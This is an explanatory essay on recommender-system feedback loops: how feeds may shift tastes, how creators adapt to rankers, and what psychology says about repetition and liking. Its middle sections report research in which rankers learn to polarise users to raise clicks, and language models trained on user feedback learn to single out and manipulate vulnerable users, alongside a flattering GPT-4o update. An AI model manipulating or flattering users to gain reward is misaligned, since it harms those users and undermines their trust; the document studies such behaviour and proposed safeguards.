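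In simulations with invented items, film ratings and song ratings, a user's probability of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1. Recommendations concentrated on the items closest to the user's first tastes, especially when β was high. Even when "problematic" videos made up only 0.1 percent of the catalogue, the ranker showed more and more of them to a user who had some initial leaning towards them. Liking a borderline video raised the scores of similar, more extreme ones, which made them more likely to be recommended.

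The proof assumes that her true liking depends directly on the ranker's score, so the ranker can never be simply wrong about her. If the ranker mistakenly gives gardening a score of 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that she will like a gardening video. At a moderate level of drift, the model then makes her true chance 85 percent, whatever she thought of gardening before. The model can't represent someone who has a settled dislike of gardening or someone who gets bored with it.

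Facebook ran an experiment on people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25 percent borderline nudity for a week. Engineers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for one group of about 37,000 and changed nothing for a second group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material than the second, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as 2 percent, without the "up to".

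The result suggests that the ranker had been showing these users more of the material than was good even for engagement. It doesn't establish that their tastes had drifted, because the same improvement could have occurred if the ranker had overestimated a fixed taste or didn't account for boredom.

### If a click does not strengthen interest

The runaway results all depend on the assumption that a click strengthens the user's interest. Neither team measured this effect in real users, and models with other assumptions produce different outcomes.

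Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, kept Jiang's rule but made every click raise interest. Random variation in the user's interest did not stop the runaway growth, because the ups and downs cancelled out. Growth was limited when the user occasionally lost interest, as she might after finding what she was after or taking up something else. If an average click adds 0.005 and she loses all the accumulated interest once in a hundred showings, their formula limits the expected growth to about 0.5. Without such resets, a thousand clicks would add 5. The limit held in simulation for all four rankers they tried. They note that the real rate of resets would have to come from data on users.

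*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a user's current taste as a weighted average of her original taste and the items she consumes. If her original interest in fitness is 0.2 with a weight of 3, and fitness videos count as 1 with a weight of 1, her current interest is (3 × 0.2 + 1) / 4 = 0.4. The ranker still changes her taste, but her original taste limits the change. Under the paper's conditions, any fixed policy quickly leads to one stable taste. Satiation models also let repetition lower her liking.

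These accounts are hard to tell apart early on. In the table above, the click rate after ten showings is 58 percent for the runaway interest and 57 percent for the one that settles, a difference too small to detect in an ordinary log. After fifty showings the rates are 91 and 60 percent. That difference might be visible in a log if the ranker kept showing the topic that long and other influences stayed constant.

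The gardening topic is starved even without any of these assumptions, so a narrow feed alone is not evidence for any of them. How quickly a real platform's feed narrows, such as TikTok's, cannot be determined from the models and has to be measured.

### Creators learn from the ranker too

A second loop changes which videos the ranker can choose from, because the people who make them track how many views each video gets. A trainer who posts workouts and recipes, and finds that the workouts get ten times the views, will probably post fewer recipes.

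Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have concentrated on whether ranked feeds change readers and have neglected this effect on supply. In one experiment Clementson cites, changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election altered what people saw but did not measurably change several of their political attitudes over three months. In a later one, on X, the ranked feed did shift some political opinions. The X experiment followed nearly 5,000 active American users for seven weeks, according to Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers. Clementson argues that feeds could seriously affect what people post even if their effects on readers are weak or mixed.

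The best measurements of that learning concern anger. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much the user normally tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets. It is still a correlation, though two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter also found that positive feedback encouraged outrage. The effect is small, and smaller still for people with a long history on the platform. It is also a response to other users, which the ranker influences indirectly by determining how many people see a tweet and can therefore like it.

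The feedback is also one-sided, because platforms display likes prominently but seldom show counts of negative reactions. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) simulated people who learn from such feedback. They generally expressed more extreme opinions when they could not see the negative counts. Twitter data and online experiments supported the simulation's main assumptions.

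Creators also act on what they believe about the ranker, and a false belief would change what they post as much as a true one. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, a 2026 study of how creators moderate comments, cites research in which some creators thought that rankers favour provocative material and adjusted their posts to suit. Some also thought that toxic comments help, an idea that has some basis on X, where replies carry a high weight. Earlier research cited in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) found that this pressure to perform for the ranker makes creators' work more alike.

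Lucherini and colleagues added creators to their version of Chaney's simulation. Each creator began by making many kinds of item and then shifted towards whatever users had just chosen. Every creator group narrowed its output on average, even when the ranker recommended at random, so audience reactions alone were enough to start the narrowing. Rankers based on popularity or social ties strengthened the effect. A platform full of specialists can still offer great variety, and the simulation did not measure whether creators became more like one another.

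Lucherini and colleagues also tracked the average distance between what pairs of users consumed. Under every ranker except the ideal one, this distance rose further than users' preferences required, meaning that users had less in common. This is evidence against their suggestion that users became more alike as creators narrowed.

The creator loop makes the system harder to test. If researchers give half of a platform's users a chronological feed, both halves still see posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranker rewards. The comparison can show how ranking those posts affects readers, but it misses any effect ranking has already had on the posts.

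## Checking whether the ranker gains by changing the user

In the last section's models, the ranker shows the user what she is likely to click, and her tastes change as a side effect. A ranker that plans ahead can get more clicks by changing her tastes. If a different taste would bring more clicks later, training will favour the choices that lead to it, even if no engineer thought of doing this.

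Suppose a ranker has 50 places to fill and two topics to choose from. The user clicks on topic A 60 percent of the time, however often she sees it. She clicks on topic B 50 percent of the time at first, but each showing adds two percentage points, up to 90 percent.

| Showings so far | Clicks if all were A | Click rate for B at this showing | Clicks if all were B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.5 |
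| 6 | 3.6 | 60% | 3.3 |
| 11 | 6.6 | 70% | 6.6 |
| 21 | 12.6 | 90% | 14.7 |
| 50 | 30 | 90% | 40.8 |

A short-sighted ranker compares A's 60 percent with B's 50 and shows A. It never switches, because B's rate can't rise until B appears in the feed. A ranker that plans for all 50 places shows B throughout and collects about 41 clicks instead of 30. B's total overtakes A's only after the eleventh showing, so a ranker that plans ten showings ahead also stays with A. If the feed has no fixed end and the ranker discounts later clicks, it shows A with a discount factor of 0.8 and B with 0.9.

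The ranker can do this without any concept of a preference, but it needs a record of what each user has already seen and logs in which some users saw a lot of B and clicked more as they continued.

### A test for tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" in a way that an engineer could turn into a check. The engineer would compare the ranker's policy with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the ranker is exploiting user tampering. In the example above, fixing B's click rate at 50 percent makes the planning ranker choose A, so its choice of B counts as tampering.

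Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate such a policy with a simulation in which a ranker made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user initially clicked 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Following some research on social media, the researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each such post raised the user's click rate for their own side, up to 75 percent.

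They trained the ranker with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the users' political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The simulation gave the ranker no way to polarise centrists, and it showed them centrist posts.

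A much cruder ranker did about as well. It picked sources at random for ten posts and then stayed with whichever had the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a safer one earned similar rewards. The result also suggests that deliberate tampering gained the ranker little, even in a simulation that made it possible. The crude ranker also benefited a little from polarisation, since about a third of its random posts came from the other side.

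### Why a short horizon is not a complete defence

Keeping a ranker short-sighted can fail to stop it from learning to change users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if some behaviour would improve a system's results but the system doesn't learn it. The incentive to change users is normally hidden when a ranker is short-sighted, because the benefit arrives after the period the ranker counts.

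Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but loses a point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present round should defect, and ordinary learners nearly always did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. None of them counted future rounds in its own training, but the outer loop favoured those that happened to give up points now for more later.

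In a toy simulation of a news recommender, showing a story always raised a user's interest in its subject, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests more. Above 60 percent accuracy, the recommender with the outer loop changed interests more than an ordinary recommender of the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the game but failed in the news simulation.

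Platforms also have an outer loop, in which engineers test versions of a ranker on live users for weeks and keep those that raise engagement or retention. If one version happens to shift people towards tastes that are easier to serve, this selection could favour it, even if every version predicts only the next click. The effect would probably be weaker than in the simulations, because a company compares far fewer versions than the simulations included.

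A short horizon also creates problems that a longer one would avoid. Clickbait, the example Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so only a ranker that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. But a longer horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible and gives them time to increase the reward. For a simple case where the user has two possible sets of tastes and can't return to the first after changing, they prove that a ranker with a long enough horizon will always cause the change if the new tastes bring a higher average reward. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

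### Penalising the change

Another approach lets the ranker plan but penalises it for the changes it causes in the user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) first trains a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose, to estimate each user's current preferences and predict how they would develop under a ranker that nobody has used yet. The method then scores everything the ranker would show against three sets of tastes: those the user has at that moment, those she started with, and those she would have developed under a random feed, which stands in for having no ranker. The penalised ranker maximises the sum of the three scores, while an ordinary one maximises only the first.

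They tested the idea on simulated users whose choices became more predictable, and so more rewarding for the ranker, if their tastes moved to certain places:

| Ranker | Scored by tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

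The planning ranker got the most engagement by showing people things their earlier selves would have considered nearly worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

These scores use the simulation's true rules for how tastes change. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised ranker still scored higher, but the estimates overstated the unpenalised one's score. A planning ranker trained on the network's simulated users scored 7.17 under the network's estimates and 3.36 under the true rules. A platform that audits its own ranker this way could therefore seriously underestimate the harm. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the ranker, so the results don't show how often it would do so elsewhere.

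The choice also depends on the weight of the penalty. With the user's original tastes, 50 showings of topic B would get 25 clicks and 50 of A would get 30. Adding these to the actual clicks with equal weight gives about 66 for B and 60 for A, so the planning ranker still chooses B. It chooses A only if the clicks predicted from the original tastes are weighted more than about twice as heavily as the actual clicks.

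### Which preferences count

Whether B was the wrong choice depends on which of the user's tastes we judge it by. B is worth 25 clicks by her tastes at the start, fewer than A's 30. It is worth 41 by her tastes at each moment and 45 by her tastes at the end.

Topic B might be hip-hop. She didn't grow up with it, and the first tracks all sound alike to her, but by the twentieth she can follow the rhymes and is glad someone played them to her. Or it might be videos that make her anxious about her body until she can't stop checking for more. The click rates could be identical in both cases, and the tampering test would flag both. Carroll and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 paper with the case of Bob, whom a feed can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy material before the change and always wants to see it afterward. The influence can seem welcome if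 the same numbers describe a different kind of material.

They compare eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve, and find a fault in each:

| What the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her tastes at each moment | It gains by making her easier to please |
| Her tastes at the end | Any influence is fine if she approves afterwards |
| Her tastes at the start | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
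| The tastes she would have had without it | It gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Her tastes at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only her next reaction | It can still serve clickbait |
| One set of tastes chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and serving them may still change her |
| Only what every version of her prefers to having no system | Often nothing passes except doing nothing |

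The seventh row covers preferences held on reflection, which are those she would endorse after thinking it over with good information. They fit most people's intuition about hip-hop, but nobody can read them from a log. Serving them can also backfire. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that acts on this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

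The way a ranker introduces a topic may offer some evidence. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, a 2026 paper on how people discover their own preferences, models consumption as the data from which a person learns what she likes. Varied experience lets her find out, but if the same things always come together, she gets little new information and may keep a mistaken belief. For example, if she only meets hip-hop in videos of her friends dancing, she may not learn whether she likes the music. A little evidence from real listeners suggests that the welcome kind of change does occur. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, a 2022 study, found that recommendations made people more open to electronic music, which they had neither known well nor particularly liked.

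Platforms need evidence of users' tastes that they can record. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests using surveys or the accounts people choose to follow. A model can extend the survey results to users who never answered. The timing of both matters, because an account a user followed before her feed showed her fitness videos is evidence of her earlier tastes, while a survey taken afterwards records her later ones.

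*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences in one step and setting a budget for the total shift over the whole period. Both are measured against what would have happened under another policy. In the two-topic example, a shift of two points per showing would probably pass any reasonable limit on single steps, so the budget would have to limit the total change.

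Users can also push back, though doing so takes effort. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a person who decides deliberately whether to start watching but impulsively how long to continue. If tempting videos hold her for ten minutes and the ones she values hold her for five, she must refuse more than half of the tempting ones before the ranker gains by switching to the ones she values. Refusing them is worthwhile only if she thinks far enough ahead. She needs much less foresight if she can make a small extra effort that the ranker can observe, such as clicking a button. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, show that people can limit how far their opinions drift by clicking less whenever they notice a change. Their model assumes that people accurately remember their original opinions,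 which is doubtful after a slow change.

### Whether deployed rankers do this

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers led by Carroll, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds already change people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) doubted this, arguing that changing a person takes long exposure and that the gain would be lost among random noise and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. A commenter offered a simpler account in which people click on extreme political content, the ranker therefore shows it, and some people become more extreme as a result. Training would probably favour the same ranker even if nobody's views changed.

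The disagreement depends largely on how fast tastes respond. In the two-topic example, the planning ranker chooses B because each showing adds two points. If each added less than about 0.4, B would not catch up within 50 showings, and the planning ranker would also choose A.

Most large feeds predict only immediate reactions, and even YouTube's REINFORCE system looked only hours ahead. Pinterest's engineers wrote in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) that they knew of no reinforcement learning system at their scale that explicitly aimed at long-term return visits and also solved the practical problems.

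Planning ahead does increase viewing within a session. In a live test on 40 million users, Ben Ayed and colleagues compared a ranker that planned for the session with one that chose the best next step. With the planning ranker, people watched 8.85 percent more videos, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. A better order of videos could produce these gains without changing users' tastes.

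Even a ranker that plans only briefly can gain by changing the user, however, because engineers can build long-term effects into a short-term reward. Pinterest's ordinary ranking models do this with rewards for deeper interest. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* looked for behaviour that preceded a rise from at most one active day a week to three or more. Saves and long chains of related images were among the best predictors. One group of rewards is for "use case adoption", or getting people to use the site for new things. In the two-topic example, a bonus worth more than a tenth of a click for each showing of B would make even a short-sighted ranker choose B. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system that goes further and estimates how strongly a recommendation will form a listening habit. A habit is not the same as a taste, but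 a ranker with that reward gains directly from changing what the user does.

Chatbots provide more direct evidence that training on users' reactions can teach manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. The company later said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

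Nothing comparable exists for feeds. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted preference change rankers cause in practice, and the live tests run since then at Pinterest and Kuaishou give results for engagement and retention, not tastes. A lasting rise in clicks would not prove that the user's tastes had changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how temporarily showing more of one category can permanently change a feed while the user's tastes stay fixed, because the ranker learns from her reactions about an interest it had underserved.

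zdgroff's proposed experiment comes closer. It would give one group a recommender and the other none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable. A platform could improve the test by comparing a planning ranker with a short-sighted one, then giving both groups the same neutral feed. If the groups still chose differently, the difference could not be due to what the rankers had learned about them.

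## What experiments show about repetition and liking

The models in the last two sections rest on assumptions about how a person responds to seeing more of a topic. In most of them a click strengthens interest, while in others interest settles down or resets. Psychologists were measuring this response long before feeds existed, and they have good evidence that repetition can make people like something more or like it less.

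### Repeating the same item

The mere exposure effect is an increase in liking for something caused by having encountered it before. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words. The participants saw and repeated made-up "Turkish" words, some once and others up to 25 times. Each word was shown often to some people and seldom or never to others. Participants then guessed whether each word meant something bad or good, on a scale from 0 to 6. All twelve words got better ratings from the people who had seen them more often. Zajonc repeated the test with Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and with yearbook photographs of men. Eleven of the twelve characters and nine of the twelve faces showed the effect.

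Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings. By that rule, going from one showing to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred, and a few more showings hardly raise the rating of something already familiar. Zajonc used this to explain why another team had found no effect when people practised ordinary English words a few more times. In Jiang's simulations, by contrast, a click adds the same amount no matter how many clicks came before it.

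Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, pooled twenty years of such experiments in a meta-analysis. The average effect was moderate, equivalent to a correlation of 0.26. It was larger when the items were complex, when several items were mixed together instead of one being shown over and over, when each showing was brief, and when some time passed before people gave their ratings.

A second meta-analysis, in 2017, combined 268 curves of how liking changes with repetition, taken from 81 articles. The typical curve was an inverted U, in which liking rises with the first showings and falls with later ones. The inverted U appeared with pictures and other visual material but not with sounds. It appeared when each showing lasted less than ten seconds or more than a minute, and when people gave their ratings after all the showings. A thirty-second video falls between those durations, so the inverted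 U, though well known, is less well established for short videos.

The point at which liking starts to fall also varies. According to *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on news and voting, about ten showings usually produce a reliable gain, and for some kinds of item the effect reverses at thirty or more. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (2004), cite experiments in which liking fell after only a few showings and others in which it had not fallen after eighty. In one series from 1972, liking for reproductions of artworks peaked at five showings, but liking for nonsense syllables and photographs of men kept rising.

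Some experiments find no effect. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which younger and older adults looked at 24 faces, some more often than others, and rated them 5 to 10 minutes later along with 24 new ones. The researchers used methods that had worked for others, but reported "substantial evidence against" an effect of repetition.

### Why liking rises and why it falls

Zajonc thought that people and animals are wary of anything new and relax once it proves harmless. He recorded skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at his invented words. Their reactions weakened with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight showings. If this is right, a feed can make a user warm to an unfamiliar topic, such as weightlifting, and most of the change will come early. The theory gives no reason to expect her to like the topic less later.

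Other psychologists think that people process things more easily when they have seen them before, and mistake this ease, called fluency, for liking. In one version of the theory, people correct the mistake when they realise they have seen the thing before, so a user who notices that her feed is full of fitness again should be less affected than one who doesn't. Many experiments found the largest gains in liking for items that people could not recognise, but *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) cites newer ones in which the effect was smaller or absent when people were unaware of the showings.

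The psychologist Daniel Berlyne's two-factor theory explains the inverted U by adding boredom. With repetition, wariness fades, which raises liking, but boredom grows, and liking peaks when boredom begins to outweigh the gain. The theory predicts that a user will at first like a one-topic feed more and then tire of it, probably sooner if the videos are much alike.

Mrkva and Van Boven propose that repetition increases liking by making an item stand out from its surroundings. They compared earlier experiments in which people had seen certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, liking for these characters was 0.77 when others in the slideshow appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Because those figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own, varying the number of showings and the relative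 frequency separately. Higher relative frequency increased liking and made opinions more extreme and feelings more intense. The number of showings had no significant effect on liking.

On this account, a topic's share of the feed matters more than the number of videos about it. Twelve fitness videos among eight on other subjects would stand out, but if all twenty were about fitness, the topic would have nothing to stand out from. The added intensity could also matter to someone who finds the videos upsetting. The researchers describe salience as a partial explanation, and the 2017 meta-analysis concluded that no model available at the time fitted the data adequately.

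### From the same item to the same topic

Nearly all of this research tests repeated exposure to the same item, whereas a feed shows new items on one topic. The mere exposure effect applies to a feed only if a user's increased liking for the videos they have watched extends to similar videos.

Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000), in *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, found that liking for repeated shapes can extend to new shapes of the same kind. They flashed Chinese characters or random polygons at students for five milliseconds each, too briefly for most people to see. Some students got five shapes five times each, and others got 25 different shapes once each. All of them then rated shapes from 1 to 5. Shapes from the first phase averaged 3.03, new shapes of the same kind 2.94, and shapes of the other kind 2.56. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant.

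The students who saw 25 different shapes most resemble someone with a one-topic feed. They gave new shapes of that kind higher ratings than students who had seen nothing beforehand. The students who saw repeats gave even higher ratings. But meaningless shapes that people can barely perceive are very unlike a video with a trainer, a joke and a piece of advice. Szpunar and colleagues think this research has limited relevance to things people consciously see and hear.

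### Watching one more similar video

The most relevant experiments, reported in *Down a Rabbit Hole* (Woolley and Sharif, 2022), used real videos to study what people choose after watching several similar ones in a row. Woolley and Sharif used "rabbit hole" narrowly to mean the tendency to choose more of the same over something different. In an article published in the NZ Herald, they reported 6,445 participants in total, all American students and working adults. A university press release, *Pictures, videos can send viewers down a 'rabbit hole'* (Fleischman, 2021), describes 13 studies of 150 to 200 people each, or at most 2,600 in total. The discrepancy makes the size of each experiment uncertain but doesn't affect the design.

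In one experiment, people watched either five music videos or one, then chose between another music video and a work task. Those who had watched five were "10% more likely" to choose another video. If they had been getting bored, they should have been less likely to choose one.

In another experiment, everyone watched the same two videos, but half the participants saw them labeled "educational videos". The label made people "21% more likely" to choose another related video. Since the videos were identical, the difference must have come from thinking of them as one category.

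Advisory Board's *How to break your social media habit* (2022) describes a test of interruptions. One group did two work tasks and then watched two similar videos. The other did the same things but alternated between tasks and videos. The people who watched without interruption were "22% more likely" to choose another video.

These percentages are ambiguous, so the direction of the results is clearer than their size. If half of the unlabelled group chose another related video, "21% more likely" could mean that 60.5 percent of the labelled group did so, a relative rise of 21 percent, or that 71 percent did, a rise of 21 percentage points. The wording fits a relative rise better, but the popular accounts don't give the share of each group that chose another related video, which would settle the question.

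Woolley and Sharif attribute the effect to accessibility, the ease with which a category comes to mind. Watching several similar videos in a row makes their shared category more accessible. The person feels immersed in that category and expects to enjoy another video from it more than something else. Similarity, repetition and watching without a gap all increase accessibility. The effect also occurs when someone else has chosen the first videos, as a ranker does.

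A feed supplies all of these conditions, so three fitness videos in one evening could make a viewer more inclined to watch a fourth even if she has no lasting interest in fitness. A ranker that learns from what she watches would then treat the fourth view as further evidence that she likes fitness videos.

The effect also has limits. In an interview with Bawa and Pelaez-Martinez, in *The Psychology Behind Online Rabbit Holes*, Woolley and Sharif said it did not hold for stand-alone short stories, which they attributed partly to video being more immersive. Advertisements that differed from the videos weakened it. They had not tested it on people scrolling through social media. In their last study, people watched two videos on a topic and said two days later what they would like to watch. According to Fleischman, they tended to choose something completely different. This suggests that the effect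 is temporary and not a lasting change in taste, although a feed that brings the topic back every evening might renew it.

### Getting tired of a topic

In *Desire over Time*, a review of research on satiation, Redden argues that this loss of enjoyment affects virtually every experience. Satiation depends on how much a person has consumed, how varied it was and how long ago they last had it. Someone who is sick of fitness videos on Sunday night may therefore enjoy one on Thursday, and a rating given at either time reflects how satiated they are at that moment as well as their taste.

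How people classify what they consume also affects how quickly they tire of it. In the jelly bean experiments in *Reducing Satiation* (Redden, 2008), enjoyment fell more slowly when people categorised the sweets by flavour, such as cherry and orange, than when they thought of them all as jelly beans. The finer categories drew attention to the differences. By the same logic, a viewer who sees a stretching routine, a marathon diary and a lesson on deadlifts should tire more slowly than one who sees the same clips as three fitness videos.

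This result is compatible with Woolley and Sharif's finding that a broad label made people want more, because Redden measured how much people enjoyed what they were consuming, while Woolley and Sharif measured what people chose next. A broad category could keep someone watching while making each video a little less enjoyable. No experiment described here measured both enjoyment and choice in the same viewers over a long run of videos.

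However, *When Promoting Similarity Slows Satiation* reports that emphasising similarity can slow satiation, based on five studies of music, art and food. Looking for what the items had in common led people to group them into one category, which made them more aware of how varied the whole set was. The number of topics in a feed may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly its user will get bored.

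Attention changes the result too. Szpunar and colleagues played 15-second excerpts of orchestral music to 40 students, playing each excerpt 2, 8 or 32 times within about half an hour. Half the students listened closely and named the lead instrument. Their liking rose up to 8 plays, then fell, and after 32 plays it was no higher than for music they had never heard. The other half heard the same music quietly in one ear while following a story in the other, and their liking was still rising at 32 plays.

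With simple sequences of piano notes, close listeners showed no change in liking even after 64 plays, while background listeners again liked the frequently played ones more. So the inverted U can occur with sound, despite the overall pattern in the 2017 meta-analysis, but it seems to require attention and fairly rich material. Someone who watches her feed closely should therefore tire of a repeated clip sooner than someone who has it playing while she cooks. Attention does not always reduce liking, though. In six experiments with letters, made-up words and abstract images, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* found that liking increased more when people mentally rehearsed what they saw.

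Mere exposure studies and fatigue studies conflict partly because they ask for ratings at different times. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that mere exposure studies usually show everything first and ask for ratings afterwards, while fatigue studies ask people to rate repeatedly as they go. Liking tends to rise in the first kind and fall in the second. A person swiping through a feed judges each video as it comes, which is closer to the second kind. A survey the next morning is closer to the first, so people could rate the same evening more favourably.

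People also seek variety for reasons other than boredom. *Visual exploration in adults* discusses the long-standing puzzle that people look longer at new things but say they like familiar ones more. The theories it reviews all predict that people prefer things that are partly familiar and partly new. A feed of new videos on a familiar topic fits that description, which may be one reason people take longer to tire of a topic than of a single clip.

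### Starting attitudes and slanted content

Repetition increases liking for some things more than others. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor’s initial pleasantness*, had people smell various odours in several sessions spaced over time. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. A conference poster by Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, reports that people came to like negative images less after repeated exposure. A user who already dislikes fitness videos is therefore unlikely to come to like them just by seeing more.

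Videos and articles also contain claims, which can change opinions in a way meaningless shapes can't. Secară and Opre, in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* (2026), tested this over two weeks with 228 people in Romania, most of them students. Participants read one new article a day, twelve in all. The articles were favourable to dietary supplements, critical of them, or a mixture, and a control group read about space exploration. Participants rated how effective and how harmless supplements were, and how willing they were to recommend them. The three ratings added up to a score out of 300.

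| Articles | Before | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 190 | 201 | 206 |
| Critical | 202 | 151 | 148 |
| Mixed | 200 | 185 | 176 |
| Space exploration | 204 | 188 | 188 |

Critical articles had by far the largest effect, and almost all of it came in the first week. The favourable group's score rose, but at the end it was not significantly higher than the control group's. People's initial attitudes did not detectably affect how much their attitudes changed, and a test of automatic associations found no significant change in any group. The mixed group's result is hard to interpret because, due to a technical error, its members always read a critical article the day before each assessment.

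Secară and Opre attribute the changes to repetition, which makes claims easier to process and so more believable. Nobody in the study read just one article, and twelve articles contain more arguments than one, so ordinary persuasion could also explain the changes. Either way, the direction of the changes depended on the slant of the articles. The experiment measured what people thought of supplements, not whether they enjoyed reading about them. A feed full of warnings about supplements could make someone think less of the pills but want to read more warnings.

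### Wanting without liking

Psychologists distinguish wanting, the urge to have more of something, from liking, the enjoyment of having it. The two usually go together, but a person can keep eating crisps after they have stopped tasting good. Woolley and Sharif's main results concern wanting, because their participants chose another video and expected to enjoy it, which is different from enjoying it.

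People can keep wanting something out of habit even when they like it less. Anderson and Wood (2021), in *Habits and the electronic herd*, explain that once a habit has formed, cues associated with it automatically bring the usual response to mind, and people repeat what rewarded them in the past. Getting into bed, for instance, could make someone open the app. Lieberman, Amir and Carmon (2023) propose that people can become entrenched even in tedious tasks, because the more often they repeat a task, the more readily it comes to mind.

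A field experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that this matters on real platforms. In a summary published by Brookings (2026), the researchers attribute about a third of participants' social media use to self-control problems, which habit made worse over time. The figure covers all social media use, so it does not show how much viewing of any one topic is unwanted.

Curiosity can also lead people to pay more attention to things they like less. Zajonc reported data from a colleague, Albert Harrison, who measured how much one group of people explored various words, characters and faces and how much another group liked them. The items the first group explored more tended to be those the second group liked less, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. When someone watches her first few videos on an unfamiliar topic to the end, she may be working out what they are, and a ranker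 that rewards watch time would record this as interest.

These experiments suggest that a rise in the fitness viewer's watch time could also come from momentum that builds during one evening and will be gone by Thursday. The conditions in the table help to judge whether her enjoyment is more likely to be growing or fading, but the conditions for new videos about one topic are based on far fewer experiments than the conditions for repeated items.

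| Condition | Direction it favours |
|---|---|
| Same item, up to about ten showings | Liking usually rises |
| Same item, thirty showings or more | Liking levels off or, for some kinds of item, falls |
| New items on one topic, a few in a row | People choose more of the topic; the effect on enjoyment is less clear |
| Fast pace, without gaps | People keep watching, but satiation builds up |
| Close attention | Liking of rich material rises, then falls |
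| Attention elsewhere | Liking rises slowly and for longer |
| Short interruptions by something different | People are less likely to continue with the topic |
| A break of days | The pull of the topic fades and enjoyment can recover |
| Neutral or mildly positive attitude at the start | Liking rises |
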